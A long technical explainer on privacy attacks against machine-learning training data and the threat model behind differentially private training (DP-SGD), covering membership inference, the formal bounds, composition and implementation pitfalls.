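# Strong adversaries in training-data privacy: access to model parameters and control of other training records

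## What the adversary knows, sees and controls

Training-data privacy concerns what an outsider can learn from a machine-learning model about the individual records it was trained on. Developers train models on medical images, personal email and text messages. Someone who obtains such a model, or who can only send it inputs, may be able to infer something about a person whose data was used. How much they can infer depends on their position, so a privacy guarantee assumes a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker (usually called the adversary) knows, sees and controls.

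In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) assume a strong adversary who knows the full training procedure, has the model's parameters, and may control every training record except the one being protected. They also set out a version of private training called DP-SGD, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the most widely used algorithm of its kind.

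### How a record leaves its mark on a model

A model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine its output for each input. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple operations and can have billions of parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the model's errors small. A loss function measures these errors. For parameters θ and a record x, the loss ℓ(θ, x) is high when the model's output is far from the right answer.

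The search usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, is a list with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each step the training program draws a random batch B of records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, x), summed over the records x in B

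The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The parameters after a step are called an iterate. Training produces thousands of iterates, and the developer normally releases the last one as the model.

Every record therefore influences the parameters whenever it appears in a batch. Most of that influence reinforces patterns that many records share, which is the point of training, but some of it fits details unique to one record. Large networks have ample capacity to memorise such details. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which standard networks memorised datasets with entirely random labels, where there was no pattern to learn.

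Suppose a hospital trains a model on the files of its HIV patients. In membership inference, an adversary establishes that a neighbour's file was in the training data, and so learns that the neighbour has HIV. In attribute inference, the adversary already has part of a record, such as age and admission dates, and uses the model to fill in a missing sensitive field. Extraction, also called reconstruction, recovers the record itself. The usual test for language models, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes it, supplies the first 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. The same paper cites earlier work that extracted entire copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from the language model Llama 3.1 70B after a short opening prompt.

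A model that correctly predicts a sensitive condition may have inferred it from the prompt rather than memorized a patient's record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that generates sequences of medical codes and was trained on a public set of hospital records. They removed every code directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt and checked whether the condition appeared in more than 30% of the histories the model generated. With only demographic facts in the prompt, it never did. With the first 50 codes of a patient's record, the model flagged 202 cases in the mental-health category, about 72% of them correctly. In another part of the test, a prompt contained a very low count of CD8 immune cells and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected. Another prompt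 contained little more than the facts that the patient was 48 and had a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories. Nothing in the prompt supported that prediction, so the researchers marked the case for further checks.

For text, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that reproducing a training passage is little evidence of memorization until someone has tested comparable passages from outside the training data. On Wikipedia text, the language model OLMo 2 32B completed unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions reflected predictable text rather than memorization. Evidence about a training record has to come from comparing what happens when the record is used in training with what happens when it is not, and the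 membership game builds this comparison into its rules.

### The membership game

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) divides the standard game between a crafter, a trainer and a distinguisher. The crafter and the distinguisher both work for the adversary.

1. The crafter produces two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in exactly one record. Usually D′ is D plus the target record.
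2. The trainer tosses a fair coin in secret, trains a model on whichever dataset the coin selects, and hands over the result. Depending on the threat model, the result may be answers to queries, the final parameters or every iterate.
3. The distinguisher, who knows both datasets, guesses which one the trainer used.

A single win means nothing, since a blind guess wins half the time. The experimenter plays the game many times and counts.

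The choice of datasets affects what the count measures. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out that drawing records at random measures average privacy, while letting the adversary pick them measures the worst case, which includes people with unusual data. A model can protect privacy well on average and still expose these people.

A simple distinguisher uses only the model's loss on the target record. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a loss below some threshold suggests that the record is a member of the training set. The performance of any attack can be described by its true-positive rate, which is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Raising the loss threshold tends to increase both rates, and lowering it tends to reduce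 both.

For years researchers reported plain accuracy, which Carlini and colleagues showed can be badly misleading. An attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses randomly about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Yet the second is practically useless, while the first exposes real people with certainty. The loss attack resembled the useless one. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership guesses should have been most reliable. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members.

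The hospital example shows why performance at low false-positive rates matters. If 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients are in the training data, an attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 500 members and 9,900 other people, so the adversary learns very little from seeing someone on the list. An attack that finds only 5% of members, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, flags 50 members and about ten others, so most of the people on its list are HIV patients.

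Carlini and colleagues built a stronger attack, LiRA, for this range. The attacker trains many models, some with the target record and some without, and checks which group the real model's loss on that record resembles more. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that when members are rare and the developer has taken standard steps against overfitting, a much smaller share of the records LiRA flags are really members, although its scores still rank records usefully.

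### Differential privacy as a limit on the game

Differential privacy limits how well any distinguisher can do, however clever its method. Let M be a randomised procedure, here the whole of training including its random choices. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

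and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Abadi and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours if one record is present in one and absent from the other.

The inequality translates directly into the two rates. Let S be all the outputs that would lead the distinguisher to answer "the target was there". The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

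true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 2 the ceiling is 0.74%. With ε = 10 the false-positive rate is multiplied by about 22,000, so the bound does not rule out finding every member. Large values are still common. NIST notes that the 2020 US census release, which was a set of statistics rather than a trained model, used ε = 19.61.

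The term δ allows for some probability that the ε guarantee fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be below 1/N for a dataset of N records. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full, and nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/N, so δ must be much smaller than that to give meaningful protection.

No later processing of the output weakens the guarantee of differential privacy, so it holds however an adversary analyses the model. Guarantees also compose, meaning that a sequence of private steps is private as a whole, and one can calculate a bound on the total privacy loss. The guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which an adversary wrote all the shared records.

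### DP-SGD, line by line

DP-SGD limits each record's influence inside every step of training, rather than adding noise to the final parameters of a normally trained model. Noise added at the end would have to hide the largest change that any one record could cause. Abadi and colleagues explain that no useful bound on that change is generally available for deep networks, and that adding enough noise for the worst conceivable case would ruin the model.

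1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters independently with probability q = L/N, so that the batch holds L records on average. The adversary cannot be sure that the target took part in any given step.
2. Clip each gradient. The program computes a separate gradient g for every record in the batch and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length and C a fixed maximum. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
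3. Add noise. The program sums the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L.
4. Step. The parameters move against this noisy average, as in ordinary gradient descent: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (noisy average).

Because each record's gradient is clipped, adding or removing the target record shifts the sum by at most C from any given iterate, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC, scaled to that limit. The limit holds even for a strange or malicious record whose gradient is enormous before clipping.

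Each step still causes some privacy loss, which adds up over thousands of steps. Much of the 2016 paper is about calculating the total. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the paper's own method, the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training run and the noise are the same, and only the proof is better. A stated ε is an upper limit on what an adversary can learn, so the actual privacy loss may be lower.

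*VaultGemma* (2025) applies the method at larger scale. Google trained this one-billion-parameter language model entirely with DP-SGD, in 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences per batch. It reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a test on roughly a million training samples detected no memorisation. But the guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate units, so a person whose words fill many sequences has weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests. The model also performs only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Google published the weights, so anyone can obtain the parameters.

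### Three questions for any threat model

The usual labels for attackers, "black-box" and "white-box", combine several assumptions. Salem and colleagues call an adversary white-box if it has direct access to the model, including its weights. NIST uses the term only for an adversary with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights but has never seen its training data is therefore a white-box attacker by Salem and colleagues' definition and a "gray-box" attacker by NIST's. It is clearer to ask separately what the adversary knows about the procedure, sees of the result, and controls in the data.

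An adversary who knows the training procedure knows the model's architecture, the loss function and settings such as the batch size, C and σ. It does not know the random numbers the program drew, because it could use them to subtract the noise. Its access to the model can range from only a label for each query, to labels with confidence scores, to the final parameters, to every iterate. It may control none of the training records, a few of them, or all except the target. An informed adversary knows every record except the target but controls none of them.

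Four attackers who could plausibly exist occupy quite different positions.

| Attacker | Knows of the procedure | Sees of the result | Controls in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a paid online interface (API) | Whatever the provider has published | Outputs only | Nothing |
| Downloader of open weights | The architecture, often the training settings | Final parameters | Nothing |
| Contributor to a crowdsourced dataset | Perhaps little | Whatever the developer later releases | Their own submissions |
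| Participant in joint training | The architecture and the local training steps | Shared parameters at each round they join | Their own records and the updates they send |

The last row describes federated learning, in which many parties train one model together by sending updates to a central server without sharing their raw data. A dishonest participant can send any numbers that help the attack, even if they were not computed from any record.

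One adversary can hold several of these positions. For example, someone can submit a few hundred photographs to a public collection and later download a model that a company trained on it. That person controls some of the training data and can see all the final parameters. If the company has published its training recipe, they also know the training procedure.

### The adversary of 2016 and an earlier version

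Abadi and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong powers in what it knows, sees and controls, and they gave practical reasons for the last two. They let the adversary see the model's parameters because models may be stored on phones. Storing a model on the phone makes it answer quickly, uses less power and spares users from sending their data to a server, but it also lets anyone who inspects the phone get at the parameters. They let the adversary control other training records because data may be crowdsourced. When strangers supply the records, a developer cannot always be sure that the adversary did not submit many, or even all, of the others.

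These reasons are not equally strong. A phone's owner possesses any model stored on it, so the assumption that the adversary has the parameters describes an ordinary situation. Crowdsourcing makes it likely that an adversary controls some training records. For the adversary to control all but one, every contributor except one would have to be the adversary or someone working with them, and the paper claims only that this cannot always be ruled out.

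*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, added an argument from simplicity. An adversary with the parameters can run the model on any input, so a guarantee against that adversary also covers everyone who can only send queries, however many the provider permits.

A very similar adversary had already appeared in work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes of data with the widest possible margin. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) describe an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the learned parameters, may know all the training records but one, and can manipulate almost all of the training data before training. The attacker also knows the form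 of the algorithm's randomness, but not the random draws. The attacker does not know the target record and so cannot manipulate it, but the privacy guarantee holds even if that record happens to suit the attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues remark that nobody had yet explored practical privacy attacks on these classifiers, and they were not responding to known incidents.

Control over the other records was the newer element. Five years earlier, *Learning in a Large Function Space* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009) explained differential privacy for the same classifiers through an adversary who knows the mechanism and every record except the last, and who simulates training with different guesses for the missing one. That adversary knows the other records but does not choose them. Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote both works, which define privacy in essentially the same way.

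The move from these classifiers to deep networks also gave the assumed adversary access to intermediate parameters, a power that the 2016 statement does not list. For one class of support vector machines, Rubinstein and colleagues could prove how far a single record moves the final parameters, so they added noise once, at the end. DP-SGD adds noise at every step, and its proof sums the privacy loss over all the steps. As Nasr and colleagues point out, this analysis assumes that the adversary sees the parameters after every step, even though most developers release only the final ones.

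## How differential privacy covers every choice of the other records

Differential privacy bounds how much the distribution of a mechanism's outputs can differ between any two neighbouring datasets, including any pair that an adversary might construct. The proof for DP-SGD therefore covers an adversary who supplies the other training records without a special step.

### From every pair to a chosen pair

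Let R stand for all the training records except the target z. The membership game compares training on R with training on R plus z. Suppose the adversary writes every record in R and designs them to make z as conspicuous as possible. The result is still a particular dataset. R and R ∪ {z} are neighbours, so the definition applies to them:

Pr[M(R ∪ {z}) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of outputs, and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. The definition does not depend on where the records in R came from, whether they look like real data, or who has seen them. The adversary may even choose z. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, plant records in training data to expose other people's records, and they note that differentially private training provably protects a user's data in any dataset, including a poisoned one.

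A guarantee that held only for typical datasets would fail against an adversary who controls the other records, because the adversary could choose an atypical dataset. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, therefore call knowledge of both datasets "the definitional assumption rather than a strong one". This is mathematically correct, but it leaves open how often such an adversary exists.

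The adversary might also choose the other records at random, or write some of them while strangers supply the rest. An average handles both cases. Let the other records be r with probability p(r), and let the adversary keep a copy of r. Write Sᵣ for the outputs that lead the adversary to answer "member" when the other records are r. Then

Pr["member", z present] = Σ p(r) · Pr[M(r ∪ {z}) ∈ Sᵣ]
≤ Σ p(r) · (e^ε · Pr[M(r) ∈ Sᵣ] + δ)
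= e^ε · Pr["member", z absent] + δ

The last line follows because the probabilities p(r) add up to 1. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) proves the general form of this step. The guarantee therefore holds with the same ε and δ for any mixture of honest and malicious contributors.

The average relies on two conditions. First, the choice of r must not depend on the random numbers that the training program draws. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) sets the same condition for an attacker's prior beliefs, and adds that the records need not be independent of one another. Second, the probabilities p(r) must be the same whether or not z is present. If a man submits his medical file only when his wife submits hers, her decision changes two records, so the bound for one record does not apply.

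### From the parameters to anything computed from them

An adversary who has the parameters will usually use them, for example to run the model on chosen photographs, compare losses or train the model further. Let f be any such procedure and T any set of its possible results. The result f(M(D)) is in T exactly when M(D) is in the set of parameters that f maps into T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality holds for it. If f makes random choices, averaging over them works as before.

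This property is known as post-processing. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state it in terms of an attacker's errors: an attacker could already achieve with the output of M any error rates they can achieve with the results of f.

The procedure f may use anything the adversary knows, but it must not access the confidential data again. If a hospital further trains a privately trained model on the same patients' files without noise, the original guarantee does not cover the result. Nor does it cover facts that a data holder publishes separately. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2020 US census released each state's total population exactly. For the published tables, the paper therefore applies the guarantee only to pairs of datasets that agree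 on those totals and on the other figures released without noise.

### What the bound allows at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8

The limit given earlier, true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ, is most useful when false positives are rare. A second limit comes from exchanging the datasets and looking at the outputs that lead the distinguisher to answer "not a member":

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false-positive rate)

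Kairouz and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to both limits holding for every ordered pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible test.

One can also express the guarantee in terms of belief. An adversary starts with some probability that the target is a member, called the prior, and revises it after seeing the output to obtain the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the odds change by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two datasets. When δ = 0 this ratio never exceeds e^ε, so

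posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

An adversary with a prior probability of 50% can therefore reach a posterior of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows that, conversely, a procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 if it keeps every such adversary within these limits, in both directions and for every prior, dataset and target.

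With δ = 0, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest posterior from a 50% prior | Highest posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 1, the adversary remains substantially uncertain. ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection, since it permits an attack that misjudges only about one in 3,000 members and one in 3,000 non-members. Developers still accept such values because a smaller ε lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Abadi and colleagues reached 67%, 70% and 73% accuracy at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% for the same network trained without privacy. The loss was smaller on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% for a similar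 network without privacy.

When δ is above zero, some outputs can shift the odds by more than e^ε. People often describe this as the δ = 0 guarantee holding with probability 1 − δ, but Kazan and colleagues point out that this is wrong and derive a correct version. Choose any failure probability δ′ larger than δ. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the limits on the posterior hold with ε replaced by

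ε′ = ln((δ′e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ))

For a small δ and a δ′ of 5%, ε′ is barely larger than ε. In their example, a company reports ε = 1.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a system based on DP-SGD. With 95% probability, an adversary's belief that starts at 50% ends at no more than 86%, and one that starts at 10% ends at no more than 40%.

A single pair (ε, δ) can also make DP-SGD look less private than it is. Gaussian noise satisfies a curve of guarantees, with a different δ for each ε, and publishing one pair leaves out the rest. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculated the full curve for the settings of an image classifier trained at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the pair alone allows a true-positive rate above 99.9%, while the full curve caps it at 61%. They propose that developers report μ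 instead, which is 1.57 for this classifier. Detecting the target is then at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on 1.57, both with a standard deviation of 1.

Similarly, Terada and colleagues traced the census figure of ε = 19.61 to a sum of two separately converted values, 17.14 for data on persons and 2.47 for housing units. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original guarantee limits an attacker's true-positive rate to about 70%, the same limit that ε = 4.25 with δ = 0 would give. This is far better protection than ε = 19.61 suggests, but it is still not strong.

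Comparing values of ε from different sources is also risky. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is a stronger guarantee than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, according to Gomez and colleagues.

### A noisy sum of clipped gradients

A small calculation shows where the protection comes from when the adversary knows everything else. Take one step of DP-SGD on a model with a single parameter, and suppose that the target, if present, is certain to be in the batch. The clipping limit C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 4. The other records' clipped gradients add up to 37.2, and the program releases a noisy sum of 38.9. (It then divides by a known constant, which the adversary can undo.)

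The adversary knows the other records, or wrote them, and so can compute the 37.2. Subtracting it leaves 1.7. If the target was absent, this 1.7 is pure noise. If the target was present with a gradient of 1, the noise was 0.7. For Gaussian noise, a remainder y favours presence over absence by a factor of

exp((2y − 1) / (2σ²)) = exp(2.4 / 32) ≈ 1.08

An adversary whose prior was 50% now has a posterior of 52%. With much weaker noise (σ = 0.5), the same remainder would give a factor of about 120 and a posterior of 99%.

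The adversary subtracts the other records' gradients, so only the added noise hides the target. The program sets the size of that noise from C and σ, regardless of the data. An adversary who did not know the other gradients would be more uncertain, but the guarantee does not rely on that. Within this one step, choosing the other records gives the adversary no advantage over knowing them, because the remainder after subtraction is the same whether their gradients add up to 37.2, zero or minus 500. In a model with millions of parameters, the target shifts the sum by a vector of length at most C, and the same calculation applies along the direction of that shift.

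All this assumes that the noise has the distribution used in the proof. Fu and Wang found that this assumption fails in some systems where several parties compute a noisy sum together without showing one another their data. Computers store such sums on a fine grid of numbers. The flawed systems draw standard noise on that grid and then multiply it by a constant to reach the required size. If the constant is 10, the noise can land only on every tenth grid point, so two sums one grid step apart never produce the same result. An adversary who knows both candidate datasets can then tell which one the system used. The attack succeeded nearly every time against two published systems, one of them for private federated learning.

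### Choices made during training

Over many steps, the adversary's records can change the target's gradient as well as add a known term to the sum. A planted record in an early batch moves the parameters, which changes the gradient the target produces later. An adversary could try to steer training towards parameters where the target's gradient is very large.

Clipping and noise apply to any gradient, so the bound for a single step holds for any parameters the adversary might cause the model to have. The bound requires each record's gradient to depend only on that record and the current parameters. If a layer mixes information across the batch, the target record could also change the other records' gradients, and clipping its own gradient would not bound its total influence.

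Adaptive composition extends the bound from one step to the whole run, even if the steps are not fixed in advance. The probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of each output's probability given the earlier ones. When δ = 0, replacing a dataset with its neighbour changes each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so after k steps the product changes by a factor of at most e^(kε).

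Kairouz and colleagues describe this as a game of k rounds with a hidden bit that stays fixed. In each round, the adversary looks at all the earlier outputs, picks a new pair of neighbouring datasets and a private procedure, and receives the procedure's output on the dataset the bit selects. The noise must be independent from round to round. The game covers a participant in joint training who studies the shared parameters after each round and changes their own contribution in response, as long as an honest party does the clipping and adds the noise.

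The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues use to total the privacy loss of DP-SGD, also covers such an adversary. It takes the worst case for each step over all neighbouring datasets and all possible earlier outputs, then adds up the steps.

Adding up ε values in this way is safe but wasteful. Kazan and colleagues consider repeated releases from one database, each with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, and an adversary who starts at 50%. With simple addition, the upper limit on the adversary's posterior passes 80% after 28 releases. With the exact theorem that Kairouz and colleagues proved, which accepts a small overall δ, it takes 96. (This limit holds with 95% probability.)

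Composition also means that every use of the data counts toward the total privacy loss, including uses outside the main training loop. For the handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues first compressed the images with a projection computed from the training data, so they added noise to that computation too and included its privacy loss in the total. A developer who trains with several settings and keeps the best model has used the data several times, and the simplest valid way to account for this is to add up the privacy loss from every attempt.

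### What the guarantee leaves out

Everything so far concerns one record, but a record is not always a person. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that specialists consider the unit of protection an essential part of a published guarantee. Often the unit is one user, but it may be one user's activity on one day. Kazan and colleagues describe a subscription service that publishes differentially private statistics daily and protects each user-day. An adversary who starts at 50% certainty might reach 83% after a week and more than 99% after 58 days, even though every daily release satisfies its guarantee.

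If one person supplies k records, the guarantee weakens in a predictable way, known as group privacy. Removing the records one at a time gives a chain of neighbouring datasets, and each link multiplies the bound by e^ε and adds another δ. The person as a whole gets

kε in place of ε, and δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) in place of δ

Google trained VaultGemma with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a single text sequence. For someone whose text fills ten sequences, the formula gives ε = 20 and δ of about 0.008, which is a very weak guarantee. An analysis of the particular training run may give smaller values. A developer can also treat all of a person's data as one record, clipping that person's combined contribution and adding noise to match.

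The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one record" means. Abadi and colleagues compare datasets with and without a record, which fits an adversary who wonders whether someone is in the data. If an adversary already knows that a patient is in the data and wants to learn the diagnosis, the two datasets to compare have the same number of records and differ in the contents of one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing a record becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacing one. In the noisy sum, adding the target moves the total by at most 1, while replacing a gradient of 1 with a gradient of −1 moves it by 2. At a stated ε of 2, ignoring δ, an adversary choosing between two equally likely diagnoses could reach 98% certainty rather than 88%.

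Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond Membership*. In their most extreme test, the target's gradient had the maximum length, its replacement pointed in exactly the opposite direction, and all other records contributed gradients of zero. Over 25,000 simulated training runs, the measured privacy loss exceeded the ε for adding or removing a record and closely matched the ε for replacing one. They also retrained the last layer of an image model on 500 ordinary photographs. Swapping a single image or its label produced a loss above the add/remove ε when the batches contained a large share of the data. In a model trained from scratch on shopping records, swapping a record did not exceed that ε, although inserting artificial gradients did. These results are consistent with the original theorem, which does not cover replacement at the stated ε. But most software for private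 training reports the add/remove ε, and developers who want to protect labels can easily mistake it for the replacement ε they need.

Differential privacy also does not prevent an adversary from learning about a person through other people's data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a study that reveals a link between smoking and lung disease. An insurer reads it and raises premiums for all smokers, including Alice, whether or not she took part. No useful study could prevent this kind of inference. Differential privacy instead limits how much the insurer's conclusions about Alice can differ from those it would have drawn had the study left out her record. Similarly, a model trained on other patients' data can learn which test results often accompany HIV, and an adversary who knows a person's test results can use the model to infer whether that person is likely to have HIV.

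The guarantee also doesn't cover what people type into the model after training. A language model turns each prompt into long lists of intermediate numbers, called hidden states, which providers sometimes store. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) cites a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, so a provider that stores them is in effect storing the prompts. An attack in the same paper recovered 94% of test prompts word for word from the hidden states of GPT-2, an older language model.

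## Knowing the training procedure

The proof for DP-SGD treats the training program's code and all its settings as public. Only the random numbers that the program draws while it runs are secret. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) also describes the worst case as access to everything except the randomness used to add noise and select batches.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

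Cryptographers make the same assumption about ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Many people have to handle the system, and replacing it is slow, whereas a key is short and easy to change.

Training programs are also hard to hide. Companies publish papers about their models, developers reuse the same few open-source libraries, and employees take what they know to their next job. An adversary can often guess the remaining details. For example, some programs shuffle records only within a small buffer before cutting them into batches, which weakens privacy. In one audit by Annamalai and colleagues, the adversary did not know the buffer size, so it tried eleven sizes and kept the best result. With a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, this method was enough to demonstrate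 a privacy loss of 0.29 in a program with a claimed ε of 0.1.

Noise should be easier to keep secret than an encryption key. The recipient of an encrypted message needs the key to read it, but nobody needs the noise after training, so the developer can destroy it. In practice, developers often keep what is needed to recreate it. A computer usually generates its random numbers from a short starting value called a seed. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that functions for saving and restoring the generator's state are increasingly standard because they let developers repeat a run exactly. Anyone who obtains the seed can recompute the noise and subtract it.

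A short seed is a risk even if it stays secret. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an adversary who knows both candidate datasets could try every value with each dataset to see which combination produces the output. In theory, differential privacy holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, as van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*. With a seeded generator, it holds at best against adversaries who cannot search through the possible seeds.

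Cryptographers aim to make an adversary's advantage negligible. Van Dijk and Nguyen point out that private training cannot do this, because it accepts some leakage in exchange for accuracy. At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little, so much of the actual protection may come from what the adversary does not know, including details of the training procedure. Kerckhoffs's principle gives a reason not to rely on that protection, even if it exists.

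A training procedure also differs from a cipher's design in that it can contain information about the secret data. If a hospital tries many learning rates on its patients' records and publishes the best one, the published value depends on those records. Van Dijk and Nguyen suggest taking settings from a similar earlier task, or making sure that the search itself leaks little. Publishing the procedure is therefore safe only if the developer chose it without looking at the private data, or counted that use of the data towards the total privacy loss.

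### Choosing the procedure

The guarantee still holds if the adversary chooses large parts of the procedure. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of DP-SGD as a query that turns every record in the batch into a vector of limited length. The guarantee covers every way of choosing these queries. The loss function, initial parameters and learning rate affect only the queries, so an adversary may choose them, as long as the choice uses nothing from the private data beyond the noisy results of earlier steps. For example, the adversary may design a loss function to expose the target, or the pre-trained weights may come from an untrusted source.

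The adversary must not be able to change the clipping or the noise. An adversary who can set σ to zero, or raise the clipping limit without raising the noise to match, can remove the protection. Some ordinary design choices also stop the clipping from working. Van Dijk and Nguyen give the example of batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each record's values using averages over the whole batch, which mixes information between records. Layer normalisation avoids this problem because it uses the values of only one record at a time.

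Choosing a formula for the loss is also different from supplying the code that computes it. A formula gives one number per record, and the training program clips the resulting gradient. Code could also copy a patient's file into a log or send it over the internet, and adding noise to the gradients would not prevent this. Developers who accept outside code therefore have to inspect it or run it in isolation.

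Honest mistakes can do similar damage. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers and makes every noise-adding step return the same output both times. If anything else in the program differs between the runs, private data has leaked without passing through a noise-adding step. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the program declares. One SmartNoise function limited extreme values but then computed its result from the original data. In Synthcity, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero.

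An adversary could find such errors by reading the source code, but so could everyone else, which is another reason to publish it. If the tool finds no errors, that does not prove that a library is correct, because the tool covers only the datasets and code paths that someone tries.

### Which random numbers must stay secret

The noise must always stay secret. The choice of batches must stay secret too if the stated ε takes credit for random sampling.

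In the earlier noisy-sum example with σ = 0.5, the remainder of 1.7 favoured the target's presence by a factor of about 120. The factor was that large because the adversary knew that the target, if present in the data, was in the batch.

Suppose instead that each record enters the batch with probability 1%, and the adversary knows which other records entered but not whether the target did. Even if the target is in the dataset, there is a 99% chance that it took no part in this step and that the remainder is pure noise. The factor falls to

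0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 120 ≈ 2.2

and a 50% prior becomes 69%. If the adversary later finds a log showing that the target was due to enter this batch, the same output raises the posterior to 99%.

Chua and colleagues calculated ε for 10,000 training steps, with each record taking part once on average, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling and about 11 when every record has a fixed and known place in the order. If δ is ignored, an adversary who starts out 50% certain can reach about 88% certainty with the smaller ε and more than 99.99% with the larger one.

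A proof can assume an adversary who knows so much that the result is not useful. Van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*, analysed a stronger adversary than the usual one and so lost much of the benefit of random sampling. They state in a disclaimer that the guarantees are significantly weaker and that they do not see such an adversary in practice. They suspect that even the usual adversary is too strong for practical situations.

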